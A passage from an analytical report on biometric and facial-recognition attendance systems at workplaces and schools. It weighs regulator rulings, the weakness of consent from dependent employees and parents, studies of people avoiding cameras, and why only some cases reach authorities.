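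If Serco's staff had opposed attendance tracking at the same rate as American adults in Pew's 2022 survey (35%), about 800 would have been opposed, and roughly one in 400 of those would have complained. The two complaints are just as consistent with a workforce that mostly liked the scanners.

Serco argued that employees had abused sign-in sheets and shared swipe cards, but gave no figures. The ICO replied that Serco could have disciplined the few people responsible. In February 2024, it ordered Serco to stop within three months and destroy the data.

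Several workers at a site in Ardea, near Rome, complained to Italy's national regulator in October 2022 that they had needed a face scan since February to get in and register their presence, according to the regulator's decision (Garante Privacy, 2024). The regulator penalised five companies on 22 February 2024. Three of them had shared one system for more than a year without adequate security, according to the law firm LCA's newsletter, *DPOst Your Data Protection Journal n°1* (2024).

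During the pandemic, the printing company Transcontinental installed face readers at the entrances of its plant in Beauceville, Quebec, as a contactless way in, and it kept them for security. It asked employees to sign a consent form before a colleague photographed them for the readers. In its *Décision* (2024), the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec accepted that controlling access is a legitimate aim. But the company had reported no security incident, only the risk of people lending or copying cards, and the Commission held that a firm cannot collect unnecessary data even with consent. It found the collection unlawful and ordered the company to stop, according to the law firm Torys (2025).

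Regulators have since taken the same position on fingerprints. The Italian authority penalised a school for clocking staff in by fingerprint and stated that employees' consent is not generally valid, according to a newsletter reproduced by the Italian legal site Foroeuropeo (2025). In September 2026, Crăciun (2026) reported in *GDPR 2026* that the company behind a Romanian chain of cake shops was fined 5,000 euros for the same practice.

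### Consent from people who depend on the operator

Regulators discount consent at work and school for legal reasons, but it is also weak evidence of what people think. Suppose 40% of a firm's employees dislike a face-scanning clock, and one in twenty of those would refuse it, because refusing means a difficult conversation with a manager. Then 98% of employees sign. If 80% dislike the clock and refuse at the same rate, 96% sign. Among 50 employees that is one refusal versus two, so a manager learns almost nothing about opinion by counting signatures.

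Consent is better evidence of acceptance when refusing is easier. The approvals in Skellefteå, where refusing meant only an ordinary roll call, are better evidence than the silence of Serco's staff, although some guardians may still have hesitated to single out their child. A refusal under pressure gives an employer better evidence of a person's views than a signature does, because the person refused despite the consequences.

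There is a case for giving consent some legal weight. Face clocks spare workers from dealing with lost badges, and ITIF points out that fingerprint scanners can fail when workers have gloves on or dirty hands. An employee who prefers a face clock for these reasons gets no say if the law disregards all signed consent. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools goes further, with no exception for people who consent. A secret ballot of staff would be better evidence of consent than signed forms, because managers could not punish employees for how they voted.

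### How people behave under ordinary cameras

Between signing and refusing there are quieter responses, which two interview studies describe. Both concern ordinary video cameras, without facial recognition.

Michel Anteby and Curtis Chan interviewed airport security screeners in the United States for *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance* (2018). The screeners felt that they were constantly on camera but that managers did not really notice them, so they tried to stay out of sight. Managers took this as a reason to watch them more closely. Lotem Perry-Hazan and Michael Birnhack interviewed Israeli teachers in schools with cameras for *Caught on Camera* (2019) and found that some of them also avoided the cameras' view.

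A survey would probably count many of the people who avoided the cameras as accepting them, since they stayed in their jobs and made no formal objection. The studies cannot show how common avoidance is across a whole profession, because they rely on interviews in a few workplaces. They also don't show what would happen with face matching. People might have more reason to avoid a camera if the software attached a name to every appearance. Avoidance might also become riskier, because a manager who searched for one person's name would see the gaps.

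### Which cases reach a regulator

Case files contain details that survey writers have to leave out or invent, such as the penalty for refusing and the employer's response to a complaint. They also let a reader compare the stated reason for a system with the evidence for it, as the ICO did when Serco could not show how many employees had cheated. But these cases are not a random sample, and they came to the authorities in different ways.

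| Place | How people could agree or object | What brought the case to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Skellefteå, Sweden | Guardians gave approval, with a roll call for anyone who declined | Media reports |
| Chelmer Valley, England | Parents could return a slip | The school's own data protection officer |
| Lockport, New York | Parents went to court | The public dispute |
| Serco Leisure, UK | Refusal could lead to disciplinary action | An ICO employee noticed a scanner |
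| Ardea, Italy | Employees had to scan to enter | Employees' complaints |
| Beauceville, Quebec | Employees signed a consent form | The company's own declaration |

The people affected, or their parents, started the case only in Lockport and Ardea. The others might never have become public if a journalist, an official or the organisation itself had not drawn attention to them. Serco had been using face scanners for more than two years before an ICO employee happened to see one.

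Installations that cause no trouble rarely leave a record. Langlois' *Use of biometric data* (2025) reports that organisations declared 124 biometric systems to the Quebec regulator in 2023–24, up 59% in a year, partly because a new law had widened the duty to declare. That count covers every kind of biometric. Torys describes the Transcontinental ruling as only the tenth on biometrics since 2000. ITIF mentions a time clock manufacturer that sold five face-scanning units for every fingerprint model in 2020. Some people who use these clocks must be content with them, but regulators have no reason to write about those people.

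The number of disputes also depends on what people can win by complaining. An Illinois biometrics law lets people sue for damages, and most class actions under it have concerned employee time clocks, according to ITIF. The restaurant chain White Castle faced a potential $17 billion in damages over fingerprint scans and settled for $9.4 million. In 2024, legislators ended separate damages for each scan. British employees who complained to the ICO could expect at most an order against their employer, so the Illinois lawsuits do not show that workers there dislike time clocks more than workers elsewhere do.

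Some strong objections never reach a regulator either. A worker who hates the scanner may find another job, as one of Pew's respondents to the theft scenario expected to do. If staff or parents persuade an organisation not to buy the cameras, a regulator has nothing to investigate.
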